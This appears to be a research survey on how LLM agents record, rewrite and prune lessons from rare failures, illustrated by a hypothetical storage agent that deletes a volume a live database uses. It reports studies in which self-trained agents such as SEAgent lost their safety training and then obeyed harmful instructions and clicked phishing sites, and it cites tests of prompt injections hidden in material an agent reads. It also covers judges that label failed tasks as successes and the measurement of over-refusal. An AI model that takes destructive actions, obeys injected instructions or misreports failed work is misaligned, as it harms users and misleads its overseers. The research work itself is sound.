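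A model may retain part of a lesson it no longer follows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers taught a network an artificial grammar and then trained it further on text that left out some of the rules. The network gave the missing rules less and less probability, and it needed more training to recover them the longer they had been absent. When they had been absent only briefly, however, it relearned many of them faster than a new network could learn them. If agents forget warnings in the same way, an agent that has an accident soon after its last one could regain its caution quickly, but it would need more retraining after a long safe period. The experiment removed grammar rules completely and did not test rare or serious mistakes.

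There is less evidence on caution, and most of it concerns harmful requests. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats the loss of safety training as a form of forgetting. It cites earlier findings that training a model on ordinary instructions can make it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that all the models they tested that had trained on tasks they generated themselves became less safe. Safety declined gradually in the two models they followed through 200 training steps. SEAgent, which learns to use a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

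SEAgent chose what to practice by finding its recent failures and the steps that caused them. But these were failures to complete a task, and clicking on a phishing site may not prevent an agent from completing one. An agent can therefore learn from failure and still become less cautious, if its training doesn't count the harm as a failure. Shao and colleagues did not vary how rare or severe the dangers were. Their results also don't distinguish forgetting caution through lack of practice from learning that going ahead is rewarded.

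*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) describes FATE, a system that trains an agent on corrected versions of its own failures, including unsafe actions and refusals of harmless requests. The same model proposes several corrected versions of each failed trajectory. Automatic checks reject those that are unsafe, unhelpful or invalid, and the model trains on the best of the rest.

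After two rounds, Qwen3-8B complied with 12.5% of harmful requests in one test, down from 71.9%. In another test, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read while working. Their success rate fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and the agent completed more of its legitimate tasks. Over-refusal also fell slightly, so the agent had not become safer simply by refusing more.

These are the strongest results here for teaching caution through failed attempts, but the failures were common. An agent that complies with 71.9% of harmful requests produces many failures to correct. FATE would probably need thousands of runs to collect even a few examples of a failure that happens once in 1,000. Each round also uses the current model's failures, so once the agent stopped causing a disaster, later rounds would provide no new examples of it.

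## Experiments on which failures agents record

An agent with a memory bank can keep a lesson from a single accident without causing another, but only if it records the accident and labels it as a failure. Many agents do neither reliably, and some memory systems perform worse when failures are added.

### Adding failures to a memory built for successes

Ouyang and colleagues tested three memory systems on the shopping tasks in WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. They ran each system once with memories from successful tasks only and once with memories from failed tasks as well. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 39.0% of the tasks without memory.

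| System | What it stores | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Past trajectories, as examples | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | Reusable routines | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | Short strategies and warnings | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Only ReasoningBank clearly gained from failures, probably because of how it stores them. Synapse stores examples and AWM stores routines, and neither format can mark an action as one to avoid, so a failed attempt is stored as something to copy. If AWM made a routine from the storage agent's accident, it would read "list the unused volumes, then delete each one", the same as a routine from a successful run. ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for failures, which tell the model to identify what went wrong and how to prevent it.

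The differences are small. ReasoningBank solved six more of the 187 shopping tasks, and AWM solved four fewer. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, later ran ReasoningBank three times on the same tasks with newer models. The standard deviation of its success rate across runs was 1.4 percentage points with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini. Chance could therefore explain part of the gain from failures.

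This kind of memory may also help newer models less. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent using ReasoningBank completed 45.5% of the shopping tasks, while a plain agent with the same ten-step limit completed 45.8%. But Hajimiri and colleagues note that tasks in this benchmark rarely depend on earlier ones, so memory might help more in a job like the storage agent's.

### Successes, failures or both

Two studies from 2026 also tested agents that learned from failures alone.

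*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes DualPM, a system that keeps two lists of up to ten lessons each, one from what went well and one from what went badly. It checks every task for both, so a successful task can still produce a failure lesson. An agent running on GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 tasks and had to search for the right tools among hundreds.

With failure lessons, the agent found 81.0% of the tools it needed, compared with 78.7% with success lessons and 75.2% with no memory. The failure lessons worked like checklists, prompting the agent to keep searching until it had covered every part of a request. With success lessons, the agent finished in fewer turns, averaging 5.4 compared with 6.3 with failure lessons.

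*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Anchor in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent, running on Qwen3.5-27B, built its memory from 200 tasks and then attempted 402 new ones.

| System and measure | No memory | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, shopping tasks completed | 39.0% | 46.5% | Not tested | 49.7% |
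| DualPM, correct final answers | 68.1% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Anchor, household tasks completed | 61.2% | 86.8% | 83.8% | 96.3% |

In all three studies, agents did best with both kinds of lesson. But DualPM's advantage in correct answers over either list alone was not statistically significant. The combined version could also hold 20 lessons instead of 10, so some of its advantage may come from having more lessons.

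Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *MAGE* that memories of successes and corrections complement each other. In their tests, success memories helped most on tasks that follow a familiar pattern of reasoning, while corrections helped with harder tasks that involve combining steps or interacting with an environment.

Recording failures does not always raise an agent's success rate. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* quotes results from another benchmark, in which ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, while ACE, which also learns from failures, lowered it to 43.0%.

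None of these comparisons varied how rare or severe the failures were, and in the DualPM experiment failures were common and obvious. Without memory, about half of the agent's relevant tool calls were wrong or redundant, and every wrong call returned an error message. An accident that happens once in 400 nights and produces no error message is much harder to record.

#### Failure lessons that backfire

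Yin and colleagues tested how 2,785 lessons affected a model's decisions. They gave the model the situation each lesson came from, with and without the lesson, and compared the probabilities of its possible actions. Most lessons barely changed what the model would do, but some lessons from failures made the failed action more likely.

Anchor therefore keeps a failure lesson only if it has a large enough effect and either makes the failed action less likely or makes the model prefer a different action. Without this check, the system stored every lesson and the agent completed 73.4% of the tasks. The check raised this by almost 23 points, more than twice the gain from adding failure lessons to success lessons with the check in place.

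The replay could suit rare failures because it needs only the decision that went wrong, so the agent can test a warning without waiting for a second accident. However, in ALFWorld the check compares only the first token of each action, which usually identifies the verb. It would treat "delete the shared volume" and "delete the unused volume" as the same action. If a warning made the storage agent delete the unused volume instead of the shared one, the check would detect no effect and discard the warning. A warning that made the agent inspect the volume first would be more likely to pass.

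### How a failure becomes a success record

Agents can also store a failure under the wrong label. Hajimiri and colleagues compared the labels in ReasoningBank's memory with the benchmark's scoring. On shopping tasks, 52.9% of the entries that Gemini 3 Flash labeled as successes came from tasks that had failed, as did 59.5% of those that GPT-5.4-mini labeled as successes. On forum and store-administration tasks, the share ranged from 30.2% to 60.0%.

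AWM had the same problem. It is supposed to learn only from successes, but about half of the routines it extracted from shopping tasks came from failures. The judge in the earlier comparison of memories with and without failures was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the "successes only" memories probably contained failures too. This makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Suppose a customer asks an agent how much they spent last year. The failure could become a success record like this:

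1. The agent opens the order history, adds up the first page and overlooks the second.
2. It reports a total that is too low, with a clear account of how it got there.
3. The judge reads the request, the agent's reasoning and the answer. They fit together, so it calls the task a success.
4. The memory system follows its instructions for successes and writes a strategy: open the order history, add up the orders and report the total.
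5. The next time a customer asks about spending, the agent retrieves this strategy and makes the same mistake.

Hajimiri and colleagues found an AWM routine much like this one. It had steps for opening the full order history and sending a summary, but none for checking whether there were more pages.

A more capable judge might still miss the mistake, because the judges in these systems don't see the pages the agent visited along the way. Showing them every page could take hundreds of thousands of tokens per task, which would cost more than the task itself.

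#### When a recovery hides a fault

A third system in the study, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), writes small programs for tasks it expects to repeat. Before storing a program, ASI tests whether an agent can complete a task with it. If the program fails at the first step, the agent can often still finish the task by other means. If it does, ASI stores the broken program as a success.

On shopping tasks, the new program failed immediately in 33% of tests with Gemini and 72% with GPT. With either model, the agent recovered from more than half of these failures. Each recovery resembles a near miss, because the good result hides a fault the agent could have learned from. However, the worst likely consequence in these tests was a wasted attempt.

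#### Random errors and blind spots

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether mislabeling matters by giving ReasoningBank some wrong labels. Its success rate stayed about the same when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and was highest when all of them were.

But they chose the wrong labels at random. With random errors, most failures of any given kind still get the right label, so the correct lessons can outnumber the misleading ones. A judge that cannot see damage outside the web page will mislabel every failure that causes such damage, the kind that matters most, even if 99% of its labels are correct.

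The figures from Hajimiri and colleagues also imply that, on shopping tasks, Gemini's labels were right about 53% of the time and GPT's about 67%. Both are below the 70% to 90% accuracy range in which ReasoningBank's results held steady.

#### What mislabeling would mean for a rare failure

Half the successes in the memory were really failures, but that share depends on how often the agent fails, and in these tests it failed most of the time. The storage agent failed once in 400 nights, so even if its judge called every night a success, 99.75% of its success records would be correct. An engineer who checked a random sample of them would probably find nothing wrong.

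For a rare failure, the share of failures that the judge misses is a more useful measure. The published figures imply that Gemini recorded about half of its failed shopping tasks as successes, and GPT about 29%. If the storage agent's judge missed half of all failures, the agent would have a 50% chance of never writing its only warning.

False alarms are also a problem. If the judge wrongly marked just 1% of the good nights as failures, the storage agent would have about four false warnings alongside the real one. Gemini wrongly marked about 45% of its successful shopping tasks as failures.

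### Choosing which failures to explain

Even with the right label, an agent may draw the wrong lesson. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent often misidentifies the cause of a failure when it has no correct attempt to compare it with. If the agent didn't know how to do the task, it may not know what it did wrong either. Retrying does not help if every attempt fails.

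The U-Mem system looks for a correct attempt elsewhere. It queries a stronger model, then a stronger model with tools such as a code interpreter, and finally a human expert. It then compares the failed attempt with the correct one and writes a lesson about where the two diverge. In the experiments, another language model played the human expert, so the results do not show how well consulting real experts would work.

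The storage agent, by contrast, has plenty of successful nights to compare with its accident, but it took the same actions on the night of the accident as on the others. The difference was in the volume, so comparing its actions would reveal no mistake. A useful comparison would need a run in which someone checked whether the live database used the volume, and even a stronger model might not make that check.

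Systems also have to decide which failures deserve a new lesson. MAGE chooses a few types of task in each round, giving each type a score:

score = number of failures + λ × rounds since the system last chose this type

Here λ sets the weight given to waiting time. Yang and colleagues included waiting time because a system that only counted failures could keep returning to the task types that fail most often. They proved a limit on how long any type can wait. For example, if the worst type has failed 40 times, λ is 1, and the system picks two of 20 types per round, every type gets a turn within 50 rounds.

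This keeps a rare failure from being overlooked, but only after the system has encountered that type of task. The score also ignores severity. Choosing a type of task doesn't guarantee a lesson about its most serious failure, because all the storage agent's nights might count as one type.

### When the cases to learn from become rarer

Unlike the studies so far, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the important cases occurred. It tested Pythia, a system that writes and rewrites its own instructions for finding symptoms in doctors' notes, on three symptoms. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and brain fog (the poor memory and concentration that can follow Covid) in 3%.

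Pythia began with only the name of the symptom. The language model Llama 3.1 70B classified 200 notes using the current instructions. Other components explained its mistakes and rewrote the instructions, either to find more cases or to raise fewer false alarms. The researchers repeated this for seven versions of the instructions and tested each on another 200 notes.

When detecting brain fog, the system swung between finding every case and finding none. When it tightened the instructions to avoid false alarms, it began to miss cases, and when it loosened them, the false alarms returned. Versions 3 and 6 detected no cases, yet were 95% to 97% accurate. As Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains, a detector that always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time.

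The small number of brain fog cases helps explain the swings. The published scores imply that only six of the 200 test notes mentioned brain fog, so each case changed the share detected by 17 percentage points. Shortness of breath had about 46 cases, so each one changed the share by about two points. Rare cases also generate less feedback. If the learning notes had a similar mix, a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of the notes without brain fog would have 19 false alarms to learn from, but it could miss at most about six cases.

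Cagan and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent monitored the results and redirected the system whenever it stopped improving. In the second, all seven versions ran to the end, and a selector agent chose the one that had done best on the notes used for learning. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and ranges from 0 for a detector that finds no cases to 1 for a perfect one.

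| Symptom | Share of notes | First version | Seventh version | Best version with guiding agent | Selector's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The guiding agent hurt detection most for the rarest symptom, brain fog. With its help, the brain fog detector scored 0.47 on the notes it learned from but 0 on the test notes, probably because it had learned the wording of a few cases instead of how to recognize the symptom.

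The selector prevented the collapse by choosing the first version every time and discarding everything the system did afterwards. It also missed a better brain fog detector, the second version, which would have scored 0.44. Choosing by F1 mattered too, because accuracy, like the average scores discussed earlier, could have favored a version that found nothing.

Massachusetts General Hospital recommends letting such a process run and then picking the best outcome. That was safe here because the bad versions only misread old notes. If the storage agent learned on live systems, its developers might not find out which version of its memory was worst until it deleted another important volume. They would need a test environment that reproduced the accident.

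The results support the idea that rarity makes learning less stable but don't establish it. The final scores fell by 64% for brain fog, 17% for chest pain and 45% for shortness of breath, so the decline did not grow steadily with rarity. Brain fog is also harder to recognize, because doctors describe it in many different ways. The experiment tested only one symptom at each level of rarity, so the effect of rarity cannot be separated from that of difficulty. It also did not vary the harm caused by a missed case.

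### How many examples a rare pattern needs

Agents can learn rare patterns very well with enough examples. Su (2026), in *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents*, trained a small neural network on simulated robot records. The network learned to choose what a language model should reason about in each situation, such as a problem's cause or likely consequences. In one rare pattern, the robot's signals looked normal for a long time and then suddenly became abnormal.

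| Past situations | F1 on the rare pattern |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.777 |
| 250 | 0.912 |
| 500 | 0.996 |
| 8,000 | 0.999 |

After 500 situations, the network handled the rare pattern almost perfectly, and it still did so after thousands more. This counts against the idea that learning from experience must neglect rare events. But Su does not state how rare the pattern was, which makes the result hard to apply to accidents. The first 500 situations would contain about 15 examples if the pattern appeared in 3% of them, but only one or two if it appeared once in 400.

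A second experiment did control the number of examples. Su hid rules in a series of events, such as A followed much later by B and eventually by C. The system found none of the rules after one or two examples of each, found them unreliably after four, and found them all after eight. At a rate of one accident every 400 nights, the storage agent would take almost nine years to collect eight examples.

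An agent might not need that many accidents to learn the danger. The events in the experiment had random codes instead of names, so the language model could not use anything it already knew. A model that knows what a live database is could work out the danger from one well-investigated accident.

Both experiments also used synthetic records with known correct answers. If a judge recorded half of all failures as successes, an agent would need twice as many accidents to collect the same number of correct examples. It would also collect an equal number of records that label an accident as a success.

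## Experiments on rewriting and deleting memories

An agent can record a failure correctly and still lose the lesson later, when it rewrites or prunes its memory bank. Researchers usually test these changes by measuring how many tasks the agent completes afterwards. No study appears to have varied the rarity or severity of the failures behind the lost lessons, although one compared memories with and without lessons an agent had learned only once.

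### Repeated rewriting

Many systems consolidate memories each time new trajectories arrive, so the agent repeatedly rewrites its lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how this affects memories. They gave the models good material, such as correct solutions, so that a bad memory would have to come from the rewriting.

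The experiments covered AWM, ACE and two similar systems on household, science, shopping and app tasks. They also used a stream of puzzles built from ARC-AGI, a test where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In some runs the model consolidated all the trajectories at once, and in others it updated the memory in small batches, as a working agent would.

Memory often improved performance at first, but performance later fell. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent without memory succeeded 20% of the time. With AWM, it succeeded 64% of the time after 8 examples, but only 20% after 128.

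The clearest test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without memory. The model went through the set repeatedly, with access to the correct solutions, and updated its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it instead consolidated all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger test ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could at least sometimes solve without memory.

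| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, but a third of the puzzles were never solved. Chance may explain some of these failures, because a puzzle the model solves one time in ten has a 35% chance of going unsolved in ten more runs.

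Performance also declined with stronger models. Four coding agents with full control over their own memories improved at first, then fell 10 to 22 points below their peaks by step 400. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory.

#### Why the rewritten lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identified three causes, the first of which was wrong grouping. When the model had to consolidate eight new examples at every step, it often merged different types of puzzle into one lesson. It could tell the types apart when it was allowed to keep raw examples, but it needed 568 examples before its memory covered all six types. The storage agent could make a similar mistake by grouping its accident with ordinary deletions.

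Rewriting also removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the household game, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones when applied outside their proper scope. If the storage agent's warning lost its condition, it might become "do not delete volumes". That conflicts with the nightly job, so there would be good reason to remove it in a later rewrite.

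The remaining cause was overfitting, which means learning the details of particular examples instead of the general pattern. After many updates on one family of puzzles, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The storage agent's experience is similarly narrow. After 370 nearly identical nights, its memory might describe those nights very well but be little help on an unusual one.

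#### Keeping the raw records

Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do while updating its memory of the puzzles, to find out which part of the update caused the damage.

| What the update allowed | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only adding entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting entries, but not rewriting them | 64.0% |
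| Only adding entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No consolidation, raw trajectories kept | 76.6% |

Raw trajectories also did well in the household game, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 90% of tasks with them, compared with 79% using ACE, 65% using AWM and 54% with no memory. On the app tasks, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with ACE.

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that repeatedly improved machine-learning programs. A rolling summary of past attempts raised scores by an average of 0.3% over dropping the oldest attempts. Keeping a separate summary of each attempt, which the agent could expand to the full record, raised them by 8.6%.

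Raw records would preserve the storage agent's accident, and the agent could keep them in an archive separate from its working memory. But Zhang and colleagues put every memory entry in the model's input during evaluation, so the model didn't have to search for the relevant one. An agent with 400 long trajectories probably would have to search, and it might not find the one it needed.

Summaries can also remove standing rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that violations rose from 0% to 30% after a model summarized the agent's history. The increase was far larger for rules specific to one organization than for general safety norms.

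### Lessons learned only once

A model asked for a short list of lessons will tend to keep the ones that recur. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested what is lost as a result. They had an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 write 290 lessons from 147 tasks in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and payments. Merging only near-duplicates left 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

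| Guidelines given to the agent | Number | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.8% |
| Short list written by the model | 12 | 82.7% |
| Those drawn from at least two lessons | 47 | 85.7% |
| All | 191 | 89.3% |

Adding the one-off guidelines to the other 47 gained 3.6 points, or six of the 168 test tasks, just above the difference of about five tasks that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise. The result was clearer for a second agent, running on GLM-5.3-Flash, which completed 87.8% of tasks without memory, 88.4% with the 29 guidelines drawn from at least three lessons, and 93.2% with all 164. Keeping only those 29 would have lost nearly all the benefit.

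These results support the concern that compression discards useful one-off lessons, but they provide less evidence about rare disasters. Only 62 of the first agent's 290 lessons came from failures, and every test task counted equally, however much harm a mistake would have done. The full sets were also longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of quantity.

Showing every guideline can also lower a weaker model's performance. The agent running on gpt-oss-120b completed 51.2% of tasks with all 199 of its guidelines, but 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. Jayaram and colleagues therefore recommend storing everything and choosing what to show the agent.

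They also found that a frequent lesson can be wrong. One frequent guideline was to stop reading results when a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page.

Some systems use recurrence to decide what to consolidate. RecMem, a memory system for long conversations by Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026), stores every exchange but writes summaries and facts only when enough similar exchanges have accumulated, with recommended thresholds of four or five. An unusual event stays searchable in its raw form but may never become a lesson. The storage agent's accident began with the same request as every other night, so RecMem might instead merge the accident into an existing summary of routine deletions.

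### Rules for deleting entries

Pruning rules usually rely on one or more of these measures:

- **Age.** An entry loses value with time since its last use or reinforcement. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, give the usual formula, e^(−λt), where t is that time and λ sets the speed of decay. A warning that the agent needs once in several years will fade long before then.
- **Frequency of use.** The system deletes an entry that the agent has retrieved too few times in a given period. This threatens a warning whenever the search returns it only in the rare situation it describes.
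- **Measured usefulness.** The system deletes an entry if tasks tend to go badly when the agent retrieves it, or if the entry does not seem to improve them. Like average scores, this measure tends to undervalue precautions against rare failures.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for deleting memories based on frequency and usefulness. One agent answered 2,392 questions about medical records. It stored only answers that matched the known solutions, and the usefulness rule also relied on those solutions.

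| Deletion rule | Accuracy | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| Frequency of use | 39.0% | 302 |
| Measured usefulness | 42.7% | 784 |
| Both | 42.9% | 248 |

The frequency rule left 70% fewer entries without lowering accuracy. But losing an entry that was essential for one of the 2,392 questions would have lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

The usefulness rule partly protects against this because it applies only to entries the agent has retrieved more than a set number of times, so it would keep a warning that the agent had hardly ever retrieved. The rule also depends on results being judged reliably. When Xiong and colleagues used a language model to judge results in a task of detecting network attacks, the rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

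Other systems try to estimate how much an entry helps. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that permanently removes a skill once it estimates with high confidence that the skill does more harm than good. If the storage agent's check slowed the agent down on 370 safe nights, the estimate for that check could turn negative. The system also retires skills that the model seems to have mastered and can write them again if later failures show that the model has forgotten them, but for the storage agent, such a failure could mean losing another database.

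Tam and colleagues tested a stricter frequency rule, which deleted any lesson the agent had not selected in five consecutive attempts. This raised scores by an average of 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for merging similar lessons. However, the agent started each task with an empty memory, so the experiment could not test whether a later task would have needed a deleted lesson.

#### Combining several measures

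A system can combine these measures in one score. In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) scored facts from conversations by how recently and how often the system had used them, how many other facts they connected to, and how old they were. Pruning removed 9.8% of 27,021 entries. The share of answers judged correct fell by 1.6 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the four measures reflects how much harm an entry could prevent.

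Adding a score for importance could help, but only if it carries enough weight. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) reports a simulation of 170 facts over 30 days, in which importance was one part of each fact's score. The system deleted all 100 facts it had used only once. Those facts also had the lowest importance, so the simulation never tested a fact that was rarely used but important. The published figures imply that importance would not have saved such a fact, because even with the highest possible importance, a fact used once and never confirmed would reach the deletion point in about nine hours, before the storage agent's next run.

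*FadeMem* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its importance-weighted decay kept 82.1% of critical facts after 30 simulated days while using 55% of the storage. The best comparison system kept 78.4% using 100% of the storage. However, these critical facts were things like users' preferences and constraints, not lessons from failures. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes prioritizing failures, near misses and events with serious consequences, but does not test the idea.

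### Lessons that fade unless something reinforces them

RSPM, short for Recursive Self-Pruning Memory, combines consolidation with deletion. In the design of Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Sleep*, the agent stops after every ten tasks, or when failures become more common, to process its recent failures:

1. It groups similar failures together.
2. It turns each group into a short rule.
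3. It deletes the raw records of those failures.

The rules then decay unless something reinforces them. A rule that holds in three contexts becomes a rule for a whole category, and one that holds in five becomes universal. The strength of a rule at time t is:

P(t) = P₀ × δ^⌊(t − t₀)/W⌋

Here P₀ is the starting strength and t₀ is the starting time. The system multiplies the strength by δ, a number below 1, after every W tasks. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The system retires the rule when its strength falls below a threshold.

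Suppose a rule's strength starts at 1 and halves every 100 tasks, and the agent deletes the rule when its strength falls below 0.1. The strength is 0.125 after 300 tasks and 0.0625 after 400, so the rule lasts 400 tasks. If only another failure of the same kind can reinforce the rule, its survival depends on how often that failure happens.

| Frequency of the failure | Chance that it does not recur within 400 tasks |
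|---|---|
| Once in 20 tasks | Almost zero |
| Once in 100 tasks | 2% |
| Once in 400 tasks | 37% |
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 67% |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 96% |

With these settings, the storage agent would still have its warning on night 401, at an eighth of its original strength, but would lose it on night 430. By then the raw record of the accident would be gone too, so the agent could not write the warning again.

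Giving severe failures a higher starting strength helps less than slowing the decay. Starting at 1,000 instead of 1 makes the rule last 1,400 tasks instead of 400, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks still has a 25% chance of not recurring in that time. If the strength halved every 750 tasks, the rule would last 3,000 tasks and that chance would fall to 5%, although trivial rules would last just as long. Another solution is to count each use of the warning as reinforcement, so that a nightly check would keep it in memory.

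RSPM did well on average. It raised accuracy on questions about long conversations by 7.6 points, to 72.8%. It scored 92.5% on tests of whether answers used current rather than outdated facts, compared with 80.6% for ordinary retrieval. The share of software problems solved rose from 40.0% to 49.1%, but this was in a simulation, so it does not show that an agent repaired more real code. RSPM also stored about 30% less.

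In one conversation, the system made errors on about 35% of the questions even under normal conditions, and these failures triggered 21 rounds of processing. RSPM pruned 43% of the memory and finished 19.5 points below the system without pruning. Chauhan and colleagues explain that they had assumed a memory involved in a failure had caused it, which is wrong when the task is simply hard. A storage agent with the same rule might delete its warning after a week of unrelated network errors because the warning was in its input when jobs failed.

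### Losing a fact that the lesson depends on

A stored warning can be useless if the memory has lost a fact that shows when it applies. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (Song, 2026) studies this problem in memories with a fixed size limit. In one example, a system must determine whether Alice may delete an encrypted backup. The answer depends on three entries: Alice has bundle M, bundle M gives clearance N, and clearance N permits the deletion. The middle entry mentions neither Alice nor the backup, so a system that keeps the entries most similar to the question is likely to discard it.

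The storage agent could face the same problem. Suppose it has to delete volume 88, and its memory holds the warning about the live database, a note that volume 88 belongs to pool B, and a note that the live database runs on pool B. The last note does not mention volume 88 or deletion. Without that note, the agent would have the warning but no reason to think it applied that night.

Song tested memories of 20 short statements. When the system chose entries by shared wording, it kept the whole chain of dependent statements in only 3% of cases. Comparing meanings instead raised this to 23%. When Song added a rule that also protects whatever a relevant entry directly depends on, the figures rose to 90% and 100%, respectively. However, the statements were artificial, and the system was told which ones depended on which, whereas a real agent would have to work that out.

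Better search cannot repair this kind of loss. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) confirmed experimentally that what a memory retains limits what any retrieval method can find. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) adds that a system often has to decide what to delete before it knows what the agent will need. The storage system might discard the note about pool B months before volume 88 appears on a deletion list.

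### The order in which tasks arrive

An agent can form a different memory from the same experiences if they arrive in a different order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AWM and ReasoningBank on web tasks, using GPT-5-mini. They ran the tasks in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, and in two random orders.

In the usual order, ReasoningBank completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks than an agent without memory, a difference that could be due to chance. In random order, it completed 4.5 points fewer. AWM also completed fewer tasks in one of the random orders, 49.1% compared with 54.1% in the usual order. Ye and colleagues gave both systems the correct verdict on every task, so mislabeled failures do not explain the decline.

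Some of the lessons were plausible but impossible to follow, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent had only a browser. Ye and colleagues suspected that the model writing the lessons had too little information about the tasks and the environment. Giving it more recovered 31% of the loss, so most of the loss remains unexplained.

Memory also made results less predictable. Across three runs with the same setup on map tasks, the best and worst results differed by 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 points with ReasoningBank. Small early differences affect which lessons an agent writes, and those lessons affect later tasks. Two copies of the storage agent could therefore have the same accident and end up with different warnings.

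The date of an accident may matter for the same reason. If the agent rewrites its memory every night, a warning from night 30 will go through 370 rewrites before night 401, while one from night 390 will go through ten. Ye and colleagues shuffled whole sequences of tasks, so their results do not show how much the timing of a single failure matters. An experiment could measure this by moving only the accident and keeping the other tasks in the same order.

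## Experiments on whether agents follow the failure lessons they keep

An agent that keeps a warning through every rewrite and deletion may still ignore it in the rare case where it applies, or follow it in cases where it doesn't. Researchers have found evidence of both problems, and the second gives developers a reason to delete correct warnings.

### Why deleting failure lessons can raise scores

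In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the lessons about failures from ACE's playbook and measured the effect. ACE built its playbook from 50 tasks, and the agent then attempted 50 different ones. The tests used the simulated store WebShop and Mind2Web Replay, which recreates recorded tasks on real websites. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| Agent | WebShop, average reward | Mind2Web Replay, share of steps completed |
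|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| ACE with all its lessons | 0.335 | 0.562 |
| ACE without failure lessons | 0.391 | 0.643 |

ACE helped in both versions, but more without the failure lessons. Ji and colleagues explain that a failure lesson is conditional. "If repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query" is good advice only while searches are failing. ACE chooses lessons before a task begins and leaves them in the model's input until it ends, so the agent has to judge at every step whether each one applies. In one shopping task, the agent found a product that matched the request, but its input still contained three rules for recovering from earlier kinds of trouble. It kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

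The warning could mislead the storage agent in the same way. On a night with no shared volumes, the agent might keep investigating volumes it had already checked, or leave every volume in place.

Ji and colleagues point out that deleting the lessons also discards the help they give when the failure occurs. A developer who goes by the average score would delete them anyway, as with the check in the earlier example. Here the lessons lowered the average reward on WebShop by 0.056 per task. By the same arithmetic, preventing a disaster that happens once in 1,000 tasks would justify keeping them only if the disaster did more harm than losing 56 perfect purchases. WebShop's reward can't reflect that much harm, because a failed task loses at most one perfect purchase.

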